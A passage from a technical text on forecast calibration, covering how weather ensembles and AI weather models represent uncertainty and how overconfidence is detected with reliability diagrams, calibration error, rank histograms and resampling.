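The starting states can also differ in the wrong ways. Some patterns of error, such as a slight shift in a developing storm, grow quickly, while others fade. If only one of 100 independent patterns grows, and a forecaster spreads a disturbance of size 1 evenly across all of them, the growing pattern gets only 0.1. After four doublings it reaches 1.6, whereas a disturbance of the same size placed entirely in the growing pattern would reach 16. Real analysis errors tend to lie in the growing patterns, because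 repeated observations remove fading errors more easily than errors that keep growing back.

Errors in the forecast model are harder to represent. If every member uses the same model and that model dissolves fog too early, they all will, and their agreement will make the forecast look more certain than it is. As with the correlated reports and judges described earlier, the spread doesn't include an error that all the members share. Suppose uncertainty in the starting state contributes a variance of 1 to the forecast error and the model contributes another 0.5. A large ensemble that varies only the starting state has a spread of 1, but its mean has a typical error of 1.22. Its 90% ranges contain the outcome 82% of the time, and adding members doesn't change that.

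### Three global ensembles in 2002

Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems*, examined how ECMWF, the Meteorological Service of Canada and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction handled these problems.

| Centre | How it varied the starting state | How it varied the model | Members with varied starts |
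|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Disturbances that had grown in recent forecasts | It did not | 10 |
| ECMWF | Disturbances calculated to grow fastest over the next two days | Random changes to the model's physics | 50 |
| Canada | Separate analyses, with random errors added to the observations | Two models and several versions of their physics | 16 |

In the American method, called breeding, forecasters run the model from two slightly different states and take the difference between the forecasts. They scale this difference down to the size of a typical analysis error, add it to the next analysis and repeat. Patterns that grow quickly come to dominate the difference, which is called a bred vector.

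ECMWF calculates its disturbances, called singular vectors, by looking forward in time instead of back. The Canadian method is meant to imitate the whole process by which errors enter an analysis, so its disturbances include patterns that fade.

Buizza and colleagues compared forecasts from three ensembles for May to July 2002, using ten varied members from each. They examined the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, which describes the large-scale weather pattern. They found that all three ensembles had too little spread to capture the actual weather consistently, and concluded that none represented every source of uncertainty.

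*Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction* (2003), an earlier workshop paper on the same comparison, reports that errors grew faster than spread in all three systems, except during the first two days of the ECMWF forecasts, when the singular vectors grew faster than the errors. After the first day, spread grew most slowly in the American ensemble, most likely because it did not vary the model. Bias could also explain part of the gap between error and spread, because Buizza and colleagues compared spread with the total error of the ensemble mean.

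The American and Canadian centres had partly compensated for narrow ensembles by making their starting disturbances larger than the estimated analysis errors. The Canadian centre multiplied its random observation errors by 1.8. Larger disturbances help at longer lead times, but they can make an ensemble too wide at the beginning, and this method represents model error as error in the starting state.

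ECMWF had instead introduced random changes to the model's physics in October 1998. A weather model can't calculate individual clouds or gusts that are smaller than its grid cells, so it uses simplified formulas, called parameterizations, to estimate their combined effect. If P is the resulting rate of change in temperature, wind or humidity, member j uses

(1 + rⱼ) P

where rⱼ is a random number. When rⱼ is 0.2, for example, the member gets 20% more heating from its clouds than the formula gives. ECMWF used the same random number throughout a box 10 degrees wide and for six hours before drawing another.

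Keeping the number fixed for a while matters because independent changes largely cancel. Over twelve half-hour time steps, pushes of one unit in the same direction add up to 12 units, while independent pushes of that size typically add up to only √12, or about 3.5. Even so, the method increased the spread of an older version of the ECMWF ensemble by only about 6% at seven days.

These results describe systems from more than twenty years ago. ECMWF's ensemble has improved considerably since then, but it still underestimated the probability of the 2022 heat records in the main comparison by Wessel and colleagues.

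### Separating the sources of spread

In the real atmosphere, errors in the starting state and errors in the model grow together, so their separate effects are difficult to measure. In *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) separated the two effects in a small artificial system whose true behaviour they could calculate.

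The meteorologist Edward Lorenz designed the system, which has eight slow variables arranged in a ring. Each is connected to 32 fast variables, which represent clouds and gusts. The forecast model calculates only the slow variables and estimates the effect of the fast ones. One unit of time in the system corresponds to about five days of real weather.

Kühbacher and colleagues took 300 true states and made 20 slightly altered copies of each. For models with a random component, they ran every copy 20 times with different random numbers, which gave 400 runs per true state. They then divided the variance of the runs into three parts:

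total variance = starting-state part + model part + interaction

The starting-state part is the variance across the 20 copies after averaging over the random runs. The model part is the variance across the random runs after averaging over the copies. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because the effect of a random push depends on the state it is applied to. The interaction soon became the largest part, so adding only the other two would underestimate the total spread.

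The methods for estimating the fast variables had very different results:

- **A fixed formula** produced spread only from the altered starting states. The ensemble was clearly too narrow at both five and ten days.
- **A formula with uncertain coefficients** used a different plausible set of coefficients in each run. This ensemble was also clearly too narrow. With so much training data, all the plausible coefficients were nearly identical, but the fast variables still varied around the values that the formula predicted.
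- **A formula with persistent random noise** was among the closest to matching spread with error at five days, and slightly better than the best neural networks at ten.
- **Neural networks that learned the full range of possible effects** gave slightly more accurate forecasts. Their spread was much closer to the error when the random input persisted from one step to the next than when each step used a new, independent one.

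The persistent noise follows the equation

eₜ = ρ eₜ₋₁ + σₑ √(1 − ρ²) zₜ

where zₜ is a new random number at each step, ρ sets how much of the previous noise carries over, and σₑ is the typical size of the noise. A larger ρ makes the noise last longer without making it larger on average.

Between five and ten days into the forecast, every ensemble became too narrow or, if it already was, even more so. The random component made the members separate faster, but it didn't raise the level at which their spread stopped growing. That level depends on the model's long-term variability, which was slightly too low in every version Kühbacher and colleagues tested. A model whose weather varies too little can therefore produce ensembles that are too narrow even if its starting states are right.

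The experiment supports Buizza and colleagues' explanation of why spread grew slowly in the American ensemble. Each effect may be larger or smaller in a real weather model, which has far more variables and behaves less regularly.

### Varying the input of an AI model

A simple way to make an ensemble from a deterministic AI model is to add random noise to its starting state. Several studies have found that this gives too little spread. One reason is that simple noise puts most of the disturbance into patterns that don't grow. Another is that most deterministic AI models are trained to minimize squared error, which, as explained earlier, leads them to forecast an average.

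The earlier example of daily temperature, with a variance of 1 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.7, shows how averaging suppresses spread. To minimize squared error, a model multiplies today's departure from the seasonal normal by 0.7 to forecast tomorrow's, then by 0.7 again for the day after. Two ensemble members that start 0.1 apart are only 0.017 apart after five days, while the typical forecast error has grown to 0.99. The forecasts are as accurate as possible, but their spread is almost useless as a measure of their uncertainty. AI weather models do let some disturbances grow, so their spread doesn't disappear, but the training objective still reduces it.

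Training on longer forecasts can make the problem worse. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared models by treating forecasts that started at different times as one ensemble. For each target time, it combined nine forecasts started at 12-hour intervals. Four of the nine started later than the central forecast, so the method is useful for testing models but not for live forecasts.

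Brenowitz and colleagues found that GraphCast had smaller errors than Pangu-Weather in single forecasts, but the two performed about equally as ensembles. GraphCast's ensemble members were also less spread out. Its developers had fine-tuned it to minimize error over several consecutive steps, and Brenowitz and colleagues confirmed in tests with another AI model that this kind of training reduces spread relative to error.

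A model can gain accuracy by losing spread, as the formula for a reliable ensemble shows. A single realistic forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the forecast and the outcome each vary around μ with variance σ². The mean of a large ensemble has an expected squared error of only about σ². A deterministic model can therefore reduce its root-mean-square error at long lead times by up to a factor of √2 by forecasting the average instead of realistic weather.

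Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Huge ensembles* that blurring inside the network may also remove small disturbances before they can grow. They compared models of the same type with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The largest kept the most fine detail and had the best match between spread and error.

They then trained 29 copies of the largest model from different random starting values. For each copy, they bred a disturbance, added it to the starting state for one member and subtracted it for another, which made 58 members. Using 128 disturbances per copy gave 7,424 members. Mahesh and colleagues tuned the size of the disturbances and the number of copies on 2018 data, and found that the ensemble was well calibrated overall in 2020, a year they had not used for training or tuning.

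Training 29 large models takes a lot of computing. *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025) describes a method that needs less. Jorge Baño-Medina and colleagues at CW3E, a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, trained one model and saved its parameters at 90 points during training, which gave them 90 slightly different models. They combined these with six bred vectors to produce 540 ensemble members.

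A single graphics processor can run all 540 forecasts out to five days in five minutes. The ensemble's spread closely matched the error of its mean for surface temperature, surface wind, atmospheric moisture and the height of the 500-hectopascal level. The ensemble was better calibrated than other AI systems in the comparison and comparable to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Varying the parameters worked much better here than varying the coefficients did in the Lorenz system. A formula with four coefficients has one best fit, which enough data will identify almost exactly, whereas a neural network has many sets of parameters that fit its training data about equally well but give different forecasts. But all the copies were trained on the same reanalysis with the same objective, so the ensemble can't show errors that come from either.

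### AI models that generate an ensemble directly

Developers can also train an AI model to produce varied forecasts. They trained GenCast, a diffusion model, to remove random noise that they had added to past weather states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the most recent weather. Each new set of starting noise produces a different ensemble member.

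AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, adds random noise inside the network and trains on a form of the CRPS. For M members xᵢ and an outcome y, one version of this score is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2M(M − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the last sum covers all pairs of members. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second rewards distance between the members. Without the second term, the model would do best by making every member the same. With it, the expected score is best when the members have the same distribution as the outcome.

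However, the penalty for getting the spread slightly wrong is small. If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the ensemble is centred correctly, the expected score depends on the spread as follows.

| Ensemble spread | Expected CRPS | Coverage of a 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all members the same) | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 90% |
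| 2 | 0.66 | 99.9% |

A model with 80% of the correct spread scores only about 1% worse than a perfect one, so a small gain in accuracy elsewhere can outweigh a noticeable loss of coverage. Also, training only makes the members resemble outcomes in the training data. If the model starts from a different analysis or is used in unfamiliar weather, its learned spread may be too small.

An ensemble can have the right amount of spread overall but distribute it wrongly across scales. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarizes a study by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, who examined a year of GenCast's wind forecasts at the height of the jet stream. At the scale of large weather systems, the differences between ensemble members grew much as they do in the real atmosphere, but below about 400 kilometres they resembled random noise. The energy of the small-scale winds rose during the forecast, whereas in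 the physics-based models it fell. Kim and Yoon found the same pattern in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS.

An ensemble could have enough spread at each location but too little for the regional average, which could mislead anyone who needs a forecast for a whole region. Suppose part of the spread at each of 25 locations is independent noise. Averaging the locations reduces that part by a factor of five, but real forecast errors at neighbouring locations are usually correlated, so averaging reduces them much less.

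### Coverage of three AI ensembles

Asch and colleagues tested how often the actual weather between 2022 and 2024 fell within the raw ranges of GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. The main test used five-day forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation. They treated ERA5 as the truth for everything except NeuralGCM's precipitation, which they compared with satellite-based estimates.

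Coverage was usually too low, with exceptions such as NeuralGCM's precipitation ranges, which were too wide at target levels below 90%. The errors also varied by region. GenCast's temperature ranges were particularly poor over India and the Andes, and AIFS-ENS's were particularly poor over central Africa. GenCast had better coverage over oceans than over land, while NeuralGCM had the opposite pattern.

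Some of the shortfall may come from the small number of members rather than too little spread. AIFS-ENS had only 25 members in this test, compared with 51 for NeuralGCM and 52 or 56 for GenCast. The full range of a perfect 25-member ensemble contains the outcome only 92% of the time (24/26), and a 90% range is narrower than that. Asch and colleagues estimated the limits of the 90% range by interpolating between members. With the most common interpolation formula, a perfect ensemble's 90% range would contain the outcome about 83% of the time with 25 members and 87% with 51 to 56. A fair comparison of the three models would have to allow for this difference.

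On the other hand, the results for AIFS-ENS may be too favourable, because ECMWF had fine-tuned it on data from 2021 to 2023. The test period was entirely new to the other two models.

Coverage was worse for all three models on extreme days, when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. But choosing days by their outcome lowers coverage even for an ideal forecast, for the same reason that the forecaster's dilemma makes a sound forecast of a record look too low. How much it falls depends on how accurate the forecast is. The table gives the coverage of perfectly calibrated 90% ranges when the weather and the forecasts follow normal distributions.

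| Correlation between central forecast and outcome | Coverage on all days | Coverage on days above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 42% |

Coverage of 69% on extreme days could therefore mean that a very accurate forecast is severely overconfident, or that a less accurate one isn't overconfident at all. The lower coverage that Asch and colleagues found on extreme days doesn't by itself show that the models are more overconfident in extreme weather. The shortfall across all days is better evidence of overconfidence, after accounting for the number of ensemble members.

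### Whether combining models helps

Combining different models should reveal some of the errors that can't be seen with a single model. The Canadian centre found that adding a second model in 1999 gave a much better representation of model error. The benefit is smaller when the models share more of their errors.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured this for ten AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and AIFS. They started every model from ERA5 on 30 dates across the four seasons and compared the forecasts with ERA5. If eₘ is the error of model m at a given place and ē is the average error of the M models, the shared fraction is

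C = ⟨ē²⟩ / [⟨ē²⟩ + (1/M) Σ ⟨(eₘ − ē)²⟩]

where the angle brackets mean an average over the globe. For the height of the 500-hectopascal level, C was about 0.50 after one day, 0.60 after five, 0.62 after eight and 0.59 after fifteen. From the second day or so onward, then, more than half of the squared error was common to all ten models.

The denominator equals the average squared error of the individual models, so C also measures how much averaging them helps. At eight days, the squared error of the ten-model average is 62% of a typical model's, so its typical error is 79% (√0.62) of a typical model's. By this measure, averaging the ten models helps as much as averaging about 1.6 (1/0.62) independent ones.

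Models that try to predict the same outcome would share much of their error even if they had nothing else in common, because part of that outcome is unpredictable. If ten models all made the best possible forecast of the average, each would miss the unpredictable part by the same amount, and C would be 1. Garg and colleagues take the high shared fraction as evidence that training data and objectives matter more than network design, but the unpredictable part of the outcome could also produce a high fraction.

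A realistic ensemble shares error too. Take ten members of a perfectly reliable ensemble, with M = 10 in the formula for the spread. Their mean has an expected squared error of 1.1σ², while each member has one of 2σ². The shared fraction is therefore

C = 1.1σ² / 2σ² = 0.55

The measured values of 0.50 to 0.62 lie on both sides of this figure. They don't establish that the models share any fault.

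It's more informative to treat the ten models as an ensemble and compare their spread with the error of their average. The spread-skill ratio can be calculated from C, and the table gives approximate values.

| Lead time | Shared fraction | Error of the average compared with one model | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.50 | 71% | 1.12 |
| 5 days | 0.60 | 77% | 0.89 |
| 8 days | 0.62 | 79% | 0.85 |
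| 15 days | 0.59 | 77% | 0.91 |

On these figures, the ten models together would be slightly too spread out after one day and somewhat too narrow later. That is a fairly good result for models that nobody designed as an ensemble. It probably makes them look better than they are at short lead times, because they all started from ERA5 and Garg and colleagues also used ERA5 as the truth, so any error in ERA5's starting state doesn't count. One would expect models trained to forecast averages to be too narrow later, since averages differ less from one another than realistic forecasts do.

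Combining models with different designs is most likely to add useful variety in the finer details of a forecast. Garg and colleagues found that models of every design had errors of similar size for weather patterns more than about 2,000 kilometres across. For patterns smaller than about 800 kilometres, models with different designs differed more from each other than models with the same design did.

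Climate models provide a clearer test of shared faults, because researchers can compare them with averages over decades, in which most of the unpredictable weather cancels out. In 2011, Pennell and Reichler examined how well 24 climate models reproduced the twentieth-century climate and estimated that they contained about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent models. Some of the models came from the same centre or shared computer code, but models from different centres were also similar. Pennell and Reichler warned that treating all 24 as independent could make climate predictions overconfident.

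## How overconfidence is detected

A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, because a 90% chance of rain still allows for a dry day one time in ten. Tests for overconfidence therefore compare many forecasts with their outcomes. Chance, bias and errors in the observations can make a system look overconfident when it isn't, and real overconfidence can go undetected when errors cancel out.

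### The reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator groups past forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. For a calibrated system, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the system is overconfident, the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal, because events given low probabilities happen more often than forecast and events given high probabilities happen less often. If all the points lie on one side of the diagonal, the system is biased.

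Suppose a forecaster has issued 100 forecasts of rain.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | +10 |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | +5 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | −10 |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | −15 |

This is the pattern of overconfidence, but 20 forecasts per group leave a lot to chance. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, allowed for chance by drawing a band around the diagonal:

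f ± 2.576 √(f(1 − f)/N)

where f is the stated probability and N is the number of forecasts in the group. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated group falls inside the band about 99% of the time. For the 90% group, the band starts at about 73%, so the observed 75% is just inside. The other four points are inside their bands too.

Combining the groups gives stronger evidence of overconfidence. Eighty of the forecasts gave one outcome a higher probability than the other. If the forecasts were calibrated, the likelier outcome would happen on 64 of those days on average, but it happened on only 56. Calibrated forecasts would do that badly only about 2% of the time.

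Dirkson and Buehner (2025) point out in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that a small ensemble can produce the same flat line even when nothing is wrong with its members. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% every day, and each of ten members independently predicts rain half the time. On about 5% of days, eight or more members will predict rain by chance. The ensemble then gives a probability of at least 80%, but it rains on only half of those days.

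### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps in the diagram. In the example, it is (10 + 5 + 0 + 10 + 15)/5 = 8 percentage points, or 0.08.

Taking the size of each gap and ignoring its sign creates a bias. A calibrated group will almost never match its stated probability exactly, and gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, give the average gap that chance alone produces:

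σ √(2/π), or about 0.8σ

where σ is the standard error of the observed frequency. For 20 forecasts of 70%, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 10.2 points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss by about 8 points on average.

By the same reasoning, a calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.07 across all five groups, and about 40% of such forecasters would score 0.08 or worse. The ECE in the example is therefore almost no evidence of overconfidence. The count of likelier outcomes was more informative because it included the direction of the gaps, which the ECE leaves out.

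The bias is largest for good models. The table shows the average measured gap for 20 forecasts of 70%, calculated with the formula from Sadatsafavi and colleagues for gaps of any size.

| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.2 points |
| 5 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 points | 11.8 points |
| 20 points | 20.2 points |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found the same pattern in simulations of several ways to calculate the ECE. This pattern makes it risky to compare the ECE between groups of people. If a hospital tests a calibrated model on 2,000 patients from one population and 100 from another, the part of the ECE that comes from chance will be about 4.5 times as large for the second population. The hospital could wrongly conclude that the model treats that population unfairly.

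One correction estimates how large the true gaps would have to be to produce the measured ones on average. In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, shrinking all the gaps by a single factor chosen this way removed the most bias, although it could make the estimate slightly less accurate when the bias was already small. *V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the data, using one part to judge whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low and the other to measure by how much. A wrong judgment about the direction lowers this estimate, whereas noise raises the ordinary ECE.

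The ECE also depends on how forecasts are grouped, because wide groups hide errors. Merging all 100 forecasts in the example into one group would compare an average forecast of 50% with rain on 48% of days, giving an ECE of 0.02. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model states 25% or 75% equally often for an event that always has a 50% chance. The model's true calibration error is 0.25, but the error measured with a single group is zero. Narrow groups have too few cases to measure the error, as *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows.

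A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on a measure related to the ECE. A baseline that ignored its inputs and predicted the outcome's overall frequency for every case had the best average rank.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rewards both calibration and useful information, and meteorologists split it to see how much each contributes. If every forecast in group k has the same stated probability pₖ, then

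Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − ōₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in the group, ōₖ is the observed frequency in the group and ō is the frequency overall. The first sum is called reliability. Despite the name it is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated system. The second sum is resolution, which grows as the forecasts separate days when the event is likely from days when it isn't. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is.

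Here is the split for the 100 rain forecasts and for the three forecasters compared in the first section.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Certain | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The 100 rain forecasts | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.250 | 0.222 |

The graded and certain forecasters have the same resolution, so the whole difference between their scores comes from overconfidence. But the reliability term doesn't show the direction of the error, so an underconfident or biased forecaster could get the same 0.07. The term also has the same upward bias as the ECE. With five groups of 20, a calibrated forecaster would average 0.0085, nearly as high as the 0.009 in the table. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* derives approximate sampling variances for all three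 terms, which evaluators can use to report each term's uncertainty.

### Coverage and the rank histogram

For quantities such as temperature, the simplest test is to measure coverage, but measuring it at only one level can miss a problem that shows up at others. The table compares two ensembles from the previous section, one with 80% of the correct spread and one with the same spread on calm and unsettled days.

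| Stated range | Coverage with 80% of the correct spread | Coverage with the same spread every day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 63% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% | 97% |

The second ensemble almost passes at the 90% level. But nearly 3% of outcomes fall outside its 99% ranges, instead of 1%, and its 50% ranges are too wide.

Bias can also lower coverage. If forecasts have the right spread but are one standard deviation too warm, their 90% ranges contain the outcome only 74% of the time. Counting the misses on each side of the range distinguishes bias from too narrow a spread, because when forecasts are too warm, nearly all the missed outcomes are colder than the range.

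An evaluator can check every level at once with the probability integral transform (PIT), which replaces each outcome with the probability that the forecast gave to that value or a lower one. If the forecasts are calibrated, the resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The rank histogram applies the same idea to ensembles. The evaluator sorts each forecast's members from lowest to highest, finds the outcome's place among them, and counts how often each place occurs across all forecasts. Nine members give ten places, so if the ensemble is reliable, 10% of outcomes fall in each. If the members have half the correct spread, about 24% of outcomes fall below all of them and another 24% above, which makes the histogram U-shaped.

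A U-shaped rank histogram can have causes other than overconfidence. An ensemble that is too warm in winter and too cold in summer produces a U shape when the whole year is pooled, even if its spread is right in each season. Errors in the observations can also distort the shape, as Hamill warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Suppose a reliable ensemble has a spread of 1 °C, but the readings used to check it have an independent error of 0.75 °C. The readings then typically differ from the ensemble mean by √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 °C, so the ensemble appears to have only 80% of the spread it needs.

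### Errors that cancel

An unreliable ensemble can still produce a flat histogram. Dirkson and Buehner describe an example from Hamill in which an ensemble is too high on some occasions, too low on others and too spread out on the rest. Each fault distorts the histogram differently, and the distortions cancel out when the occasions are combined.

The ratio of spread to error has a similar weakness. In one of their simulations, Dirkson and Buehner used ensemble members that varied too much from day to day, with a variance of 4 around the long-term average compared with 1 for the real outcomes. They chose the correlations so that the average spread still matched the error. The rank histogram was also flat, but the ensemble was badly wrong whenever it forecast something unusual. By their figures, when the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the members give an 88% chance of an outcome above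 2, but the true chance is less than 1%. The reliability diagram showed the problem because it groups days by their forecast.

They found a milder version in Canada's operational ensemble, using five-day forecasts of the temperature about 750 metres up. Over the south-eastern United States, the spread matched the error and the histogram was nearly flat once they removed the average bias, but the ensemble still forecast extreme heat too often.

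Relying on the ratio can even lead a forecaster to the wrong remedy. In another simulation, the spread was 0.63 and the error 1.0, which looks like overconfidence. But the members' departures from normal were all twice as large as they should have been. Halving them reduced both the spread and the error to 0.32. Widening the ensemble instead would have raised the spread to match the error, but left the error at 1.0. Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend checking separately whether the members have the same average as the outcomes, whether they vary as much, and whether they correlate with one another as strongly as they do with the outcome.

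### Good averages that hide bad forecasts

Evaluators can repeat a test for each region, season or type of forecast to find failures that an overall average hides. They need to choose the groups before looking at the results, or test those groups on new data. If they test 100 regions at the 5% level, about five will fail by chance even if the system is calibrated everywhere.

Judging forecasts only on days with extreme outcomes makes even an ideal forecast look bad, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two checks. The first compares the average forecast probability of exceeding a threshold with how often outcomes exceed it. The second compares the outcomes above the threshold with the part of each forecast above it. An ideal forecast passes both, but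 three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks that generate samples, did not for extreme winds.

Which forecast is best can also depend on the decision it is used for. *Evaluating weather forecasts from a decision maker's perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen on simulated decisions in Europe in 2021. The two had similar overall scores for temperature. For decisions about protecting people from heat, ArchesWeatherGen often predicted the costs more accurately at high temperature thresholds, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

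Raeth and Ludwig's measure doesn't isolate calibration, though. They took the absolute difference between expected and actual cost for each forecast before averaging. Like the absolute-difference penalty described in the first section, this can give a better score to a forecast made with certainty than to one that reflects the real uncertainty. They also checked each model against different reference data, which can change a ranking by itself.

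### Correlated outcomes

All these tests are weaker when outcomes are correlated. For example, an evaluator might check whether 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes or only 80% by raising an alarm when the misses reach a set number.

| Independent outcomes | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of alarm if coverage is 90% | Chance of alarm if coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 32% |
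| 50 | 9 | 6% | 69% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 99% |

A test on fifty independent outcomes will usually detect the overconfidence, but a test on ten usually won't. If the fifty outcomes are days from ten separate five-day weather patterns, and the ranges either contain the outcome on all five days of a pattern or miss it on all five, the effective sample size is 10. An evaluator who ignores this correlation and keeps the cut-off of nine misses will trust the test too much. The test will wrongly label a calibrated forecaster overconfident 26% of the time, because two missed patterns produce ten misses.

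Block resampling is a general way to allow for this.

1. Divide the record into blocks long enough that different blocks are nearly independent, such as two weeks. Keep all locations for the same dates in the same block, because neighbouring places share weather.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Recalculate the coverage, ECE or other measure.
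4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The variation among the results shows how uncertain the original figure is.

Resampling single days would break up the runs of similar outcomes and make the figure look too certain. Resampling blocks of consecutive days preserves those runs within each block, but it requires many blocks. If all the record heat in a dataset came from two heatwaves, resampling cannot show how a third would have changed the figure.

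Weather forecasters can also use the timing of forecasts to test reliability. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) proves that the ranks of outcomes within a reliable ensemble are independent once they are at least one lead time apart. When a forecaster issues a ten-day forecast today, today's outcome is already known. If the forecaster could use past outcomes to predict where the new one will rank, the ensemble would have failed to use available information and so would not be reliable.

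For daily forecasts L days ahead, the evaluator therefore only has to estimate correlations up to L − 1 days apart. For a simple count of misses, the correction multiplies the variance by

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_(L−1))

where ρₗ is the correlation between misses l days apart. If the correlation falls evenly from 0.9 at one day to 0.1 at nine days, the factor is 10, so 500 daily forecasts are worth only 50 independent ones.

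Bröcker tested this idea on a simulated ensemble that was reliable by design, using 100 forecasts made ten steps ahead. The standard test of the rank histogram gave a p-value of 0.0019, meaning that a reliable ensemble would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven histogram. The corrected test gave 0.72. In a simulation of fluid flow, the correction changed the p-value only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.33, so its importance has to be measured in each case.

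Bröcker also discusses Daniel Wilks's 2010 correction for the Brier score. The correction requires specific assumptions about how the forecasts and outcomes are correlated. The problem is worst for accurate forecasts of rare events. Accurate forecasts of persistent weather must also persist from day to day, so testing good forecasting systems often requires the longest records.

### Warnings before the outcome is known

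Users often need to know whether to trust a forecast before they can check it. One approach is to measure how unusual the input is. Checking each variable separately isn't enough, because ordinary values can form an unusual combination. Suppose wind speeds at two heights have a correlation of 0.9. If x and y are their distances from the average in standard deviations, a suitable measure is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

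When both winds are two standard deviations above average, d² is 4.2. When one is two standard deviations above and the other is two below, d² is 80. If the training data follow a normal distribution, 99% of them have a d² below 9.2, so the second input is far outside the training data even though neither wind speed is unusual on its own.

A developer with a large batch of new inputs can train a classifier to tell them apart from the old ones. If the classifier succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the distribution has changed.

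Neither check measures overconfidence directly. Some shifts leave calibration intact, as the expectation consistency condition of Dong and colleagues shows, and a change in the relation between input and outcome may leave the inputs looking normal. The result also depends on where the developer measures distance. Lehmann and colleagues found that clouds changed the internal representations of satellite-image models surprisingly little, so a distance measured there could be small even when the change is obvious in the image.

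Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. In Kohli's nine-judge study, the majority vote was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Flagging every pair on which the judges disagreed would have caught about 250 of those errors, but it would have flagged 681 pairs in total. On the other 29 or so errors, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

No warning threshold would catch an error that all the models share, because it produces no disagreement. Only past outcomes can show how often the models are wrong when they agree, so Dirkson and Buehner compare how strongly ensemble members correlate with one another and with the truth. In the region where the Canadian ensemble looked reliable, the members mostly correlated more strongly with one another than with the actual weather.

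### What feedback makes possible

The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965, so its forecasters soon had many outcomes to learn from. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked four experienced forecasters in Denver to forecast temperature ranges too. Two chose ranges they believed had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low, and the observed frequencies matched these probabilities very closely. The other two gave probabilities for ranges fixed at 5 °F and 9 °F wide, and their probabilities were considerably too high on average. Only two people used each method, so the difference may reflect the forecasters more than the method.

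Three years later, Murphy and Winkler concluded from several American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature (*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, 1977).

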